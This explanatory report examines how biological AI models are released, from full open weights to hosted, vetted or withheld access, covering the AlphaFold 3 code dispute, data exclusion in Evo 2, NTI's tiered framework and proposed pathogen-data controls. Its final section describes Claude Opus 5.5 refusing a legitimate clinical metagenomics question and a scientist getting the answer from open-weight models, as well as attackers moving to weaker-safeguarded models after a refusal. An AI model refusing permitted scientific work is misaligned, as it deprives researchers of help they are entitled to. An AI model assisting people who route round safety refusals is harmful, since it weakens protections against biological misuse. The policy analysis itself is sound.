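Anthropic could relax Fable 5's filter in August because the model runs on computers the company controls. A developer who releases a biological model for anyone to download cannot change or recall the copies people already have. Developers who release models this way therefore have to weigh medical benefit against misuse before release, when they know the least about both.

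### What an open model lets people do

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) divides a model into three parts that a developer can share or withhold: the code, the training data, and the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the code and the weights can run the finished model, and anyone with the code and the data can train an equivalent one if they can afford the computing.

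Medicine gains from openness partly because other scientists can find out where a model goes wrong. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 with its code in 2021, and outsiders spent much time working out when its predictions succeed and fail. Researchers also extended the code to design proteins and to predict how proteins fit together, as Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues note in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*.

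Free tools matter most for diseases that attract little commercial investment. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Oxford used AlphaFold to help determine the structure of a malaria protein that might go into a vaccine, while others used it to study tuberculosis and cholera. These examples come from DeepMind itself, and not all of them required an open model. DeepMind and a European research institute put 200 million predicted structures in a free database, which is enough for a scientist who only wants to look up a protein. Open weights help most when someone wants to adapt the model to a problem its developers didn't consider.

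Open release benefits poorer laboratories because they don't have to pay a licence fee or get a foreign company's approval. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports a worry that badly designed safeguards would hurt researchers with few resources, who rely on open software to study and counter disease. Rosetta Commons is a group of protein-design researchers, so any restriction would affect its own members.

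A free model download is of little use to a laboratory without powerful computers or people who can run the software. Carter and Butchello argue that a developer can often reach more scientists by hosting the model and offering access through an API, which returns the model's answers without releasing the model itself. But those scientists then depend on the host, which can limit requests, exclude a country or shut down. Users of Fable 5 lost access to it for 19 days in June 2026.

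Developers who release a model openly also can no longer recall it, see what people do with it, or decide who has it. Some version of a fully open model will probably always be available, and users can remove any safeguards built into it.

### From full release to none

Developers can choose among several degrees of openness. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design fully released RFdiffusion3 in December 2025. The model designs proteins about ten times as fast as its predecessor, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's review *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026). Full release leaves scientists' access unrestricted, but the only protection against misuse comes from obstacles outside the model, such as synthesis screening and the difficulty of laboratory work.

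A developer can instead leave sensitive data out of the training and then release the model. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model then did poorly at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. The protein model ESM3 also got noticeably worse at virus tasks when its developers left out viral proteins. The exclusions are meant to limit what a model can do with viruses, but they also limit its use to scientists who want to anticipate a virus's next variant and update a vaccine. Researchers who work on cancer or bacteria lose much less. The protection is incomplete because people who download a model can alter it.

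A stricter choice is to offer the model only through a website, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. Anyone could use it free for non-commercial work, but users were limited to ten predictions a day at first, and later 20. They also had to choose from a fixed list of small molecules, so they could not test a new drug candidate. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* quotes Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who said this would be enough for a cell biologist interested in one or two proteins but not for someone developing new methods. Website-only access allowed DeepMind to monitor how people used the model, screen their requests and withdraw it if necessary.

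Trusted access goes further and admits only verified users. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science chose it for some data and software from a study of weaknesses in synthesis screening, because this material could have helped someone evade the screening. Scientists who want to verify the study have to apply, and the hosts must spend time checking them. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans something similar for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a collection of data and AI tools for vaccine makers, researchers and public health officials around the world. Its access rules will depend on how easily someone could misuse each item.

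NTI reports that Nabla Bio and Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, give outsiders no access to their latest models. Patients may still benefit if the companies' drugs work, but other scientists cannot check the models or apply them to diseases the companies ignore. Outside attackers cannot use the models either, unless someone steals them. NTI adds that secrecy makes it harder for governments to know what such models can do, so they might learn of a dangerous ability late.

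### Why DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3

The scientists who protested about AlphaFold 3 were angry with *Nature* as well as with DeepMind. The journal normally expects authors to share their code, but it published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without any. Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper, had repeatedly asked for the code and not received it. DeepMind supplied pseudocode, an outline of the method, which Wankowicz and colleagues thought would take months to turn into working software. By the end of May, more than 1,000 scientists had signed their protest letter.

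DeepMind gave way after the first 500 or so signatures and promised to release AlphaFold 3 for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues that the licence covered only non-commercial use and that people had to apply for the weights and wait two or three days for approval. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a repost of *Nature*'s news report, only academics could get the weights.

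Biosecurity came up in the dispute over AlphaFold 3's code mainly because *Nature* mentioned it. Magdalena Skipper, the editor in chief, said that the journal considers "the potential implications for biosecurity", among other things, when it decides whether authors must share code (Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024)). DeepMind said that releasing the model through a website balanced researchers' access against the company's commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs.

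DeepMind's own safety assessment also makes security an unlikely reason for restricting AlphaFold 3. The company consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the model added no material risk compared with other easily available structure-prediction tools. It tested some screening of requests on the website, but described this as practice for more powerful future models. A ban on commercial use also keeps out rival drug companies, but an attacker would ignore it.

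The protesters accepted that a company is entitled to keep a valuable product to itself, but objected to giving that product the standing of a peer-reviewed paper that nobody could check. DeepMind would have had a commercial reason to withhold AlphaFold 3 even if nobody had ever worried about engineered pandemics, so not every closed model can be blamed on alarm about bioweapons.

Outsiders took less than two years to produce open alternatives to the model, which came from one of the world's richest laboratories. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University started to rebuild it from the published outline, and by the spring of 2026 the OpenFold consortium had released preview versions, along with all its training data. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* covers this work. Another open model, Boltz-2, was in wide use by then.

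### Dangerous tools are as open as harmless ones

If developers took misuse into account, the riskiest tools should be the hardest to get. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tested this in 2025. They found more than 1,100 biological AI tools, developed in 76 countries, and assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they need individual review. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

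Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 high-concern tools (61.5 percent) were fully open. The index showed no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it.

This finding suggests that developers base release decisions on considerations other than risk, such as academic custom, journals' rules or the hope of profit. Open tools were no more dangerous than closed ones, so the finding does not show that open developers are especially reckless.

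With only 57 tools, a weak correlation could easily go unnoticed. RAND and its partner chose the tools for being advanced and varied, so they are not typical of the field. According to Zakaria (2026) in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, availability was part of the assessment. If availability helped to earn a tool a red rating, the figure of eight in 13 would make dangerous tools look more open than they are. The lack of correlation is the more reliable result because it is based on comparing access with potential for misuse alone.

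Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that outsiders cannot check the individual ratings, because the index does not name the tools it assessed. The secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of the most dangerous tools would help attackers. RAND is now building an observatory that will keep the ratings up to date, with summaries for the public and details for trusted governments. Developers will also get a calculator for estimating the risk of their own tools.

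### Matching access to risk

NTI's framework, which Carter and Butchello wrote after interviews and a workshop with scientists and biosecurity experts, is meant to make access depend on risk. It sorts tools into four levels and sets easier conditions for using a hosted model than for downloading it.

| Risk of misuse | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
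| 1. Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | The same, if they also have a reason to use it | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4. High | The same, if they also have a specific project that needs it | The same, if they also have a reason to use it |

For the second level, a host might check only an email address and an institution. For the third, it would confirm the person's identity and scientific work, and for the fourth, it would look at grant documents or call a colleague.

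Carter and Butchello do not rate named models, but two of their examples resemble AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2. Level 1 includes a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules, much as AlphaFold 3 does. Level 2 includes a broad model, untested in the laboratory, of genomes or proteins from across the living world. Evo 2 is similar, except that its developers removed some viral data and laboratory work has since confirmed some of its phage designs. On this reading, anyone should be able to download AlphaFold 3, and people should have to identify themselves before downloading Evo 2, which is the reverse of current practice.

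The framework would leave most tools alone. NTI wants restrictions aimed at the most powerful models, and Carter and Butchello expect few tools to reach the upper two levels. But even light checks cost money, and a small university group whose members leave every few years may struggle to maintain them. Tests of legitimacy also tend to favour established institutions in rich countries. For this reason, one of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted a human to make the decisions. Another said scientists might be afraid to identify themselves if their research could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

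Shared platforms would spare each developer the work of vetting users, though foreign scientists might distrust one run by the American government. Yassif, who works on biosecurity at NTI, says the organisation will next define the risk levels more precisely and help build a platform to show how vetted access can work. The framework is voluntary, and many journals and funders still require open release.

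### Restricting a small class of data

Bloomfield and colleagues would apply controls earlier, to the data used to build models. They argue that computing and code are now widely available, whereas good data on pathogens take money and expertise to produce. More than 100 researchers endorsed some form of data control at a 2025 meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on limits for early genetic engineering.

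The proposal has five "Biosecurity Data Levels". Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers general information about viruses that infect eukaryotes, and users would have to register. The conditions tighten with each level until Level 4, which covers data on what makes a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. Scientists would need advance approval to use Level 4 data, and would analyse it inside a secure computing system without taking a copy. Researchers in England already study patients' records this way.

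Several features of the proposed rules should limit the harm to medicine. The rules would apply only to new data, so everything already public would stay public. The government would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing does the most good. An independent board would write the rules, officials would have to decide by a deadline, and scientists could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want these guarantees because the committees that control access to human genetic data at the NIH can take months to decide, and some of their decisions have seemed arbitrary.

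The proposal could help open science, since developers would have less reason to withhold a model if the data that would make it dangerous were hard to get. The University of Virginia post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats control of data and control of tools as complementary ways to decide who can use powerful biological AI and on what terms.

Still, researchers need the restricted data to develop vaccines and antiviral drugs against the most dangerous viruses. After 2002, American papers on anthrax became far more expensive to produce, probably in part because of new security rules. Secure computing systems are also expensive, and nobody has yet shown that they work for training large AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to fund one that small laboratories could use.

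The levels are also based on a provisional scientific assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does before it can predict dangerous traits. Some models already predict aspects of a virus's fitness from genetic sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the scheme if models became good at this. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, because data cross borders easily.

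Guerra of RAND would give only legitimate scientists access to the most easily misused data. She also told Owens that she wants "big moonshot projects" to produce data for curing diseases. Drug companies already keep much of their data secret, so she worries more about what universities and research institutes publish.

### Where people go when a model refuses

One developer's restrictions are less effective if people can get the same help elsewhere. This applies to general-purpose models as well as biological ones, and a small comparison from September 2026 shows how easy switching can be.

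bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a blog post by the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, describes a question about clinical metagenomics, in which doctors sequence all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find out what is causing an infection. Human DNA gets in the way, and Quick asked how a soap-like plant compound helps to remove it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick graded their reports between 60 and 85 percent. Claude Opus 5, the previous version, also answered and got 75 percent.

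The exercise cost $4.59 and used one question, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers. It doesn't establish how often Claude refuses such questions or whether open models are generally as good, but it does show that a scientist with a reasonable question could get round a refusal within minutes, in this case while still using an Anthropic model.

Attackers can switch models too. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reported that Chinese models were about as capable as American ones but complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Those figures are more than a year old and do not measure biological risk. But DeepSeek-V3.1 also refused very few of the questions in BioTIER, the 2026 test of dangerous biology questions. In one case Anthropic disclosed, a group took its request to a model with weaker safeguards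 as soon as Claude refused.

A restriction therefore does less harm and less good when people can switch to another model, as the critics' point about Chinese models implied. If open-weight models are six months behind the best closed ones, refusing to help with a new task delays both attackers and honest scientists by six months. If an open model can already do the task, the refusal mostly sends people to a competitor.

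Attackers and medical users will not switch to another model equally often. A determined attacker has a strong reason to look for one, while a doctor with a passing question may give up, and a hospital may forbid staff to use unapproved software. In that case, the restriction deprives patients of some benefit and protects them very little. But an impulsive or unskilled attacker, the kind Amodei fears most, may also give up.

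Switching to open-weight models also makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic found its five suspicious cases because the people were using Claude. If they switch to running an open-weight model on their own computers, no company can see what they ask.

A company that acts alone can protect people only to the extent that its model is better than the open ones. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says that open-weight models are rapidly closing the gap. The gap may not close, because open models depend on companies willing to give them away, and NTI notes that Alibaba, one of China's main developers, may be moving towards closed releases.

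Developers of biological models often have no lead to protect, because universities in many countries build such models with modest computing power and publish them. The 57 tools in RAND's index came from 24 countries. General-purpose agents may weaken restrictions further by helping people create their own biological tools, a use that Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) includes among those relevant to biosecurity. A lone developer achieves little by withholding an ordinary protein-design model, but may achieve much more by withholding a model trained on new and costly pathogen data, because others cannot easily copy it.

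Supporters of restriction can reply that even a lead of a few months is valuable. During that time a company can give the stronger model to vaccine researchers and public health agencies, and warn governments what open models will soon be able to do. If the lead stays at six months, defenders get six months' notice of each new ability, and attackers are always working with older tools.

The value of closed models' lead over open models depends on how people use the time. The new American rules on synthesis screening take full effect in October 2027. Open models that are six months behind will match the closed models of December 2026 by June 2027, before the rules fully apply, but a one-year lead would last until they did. A government that is dismissing public health staff and cancelling vaccine projects gains much less from either lead.
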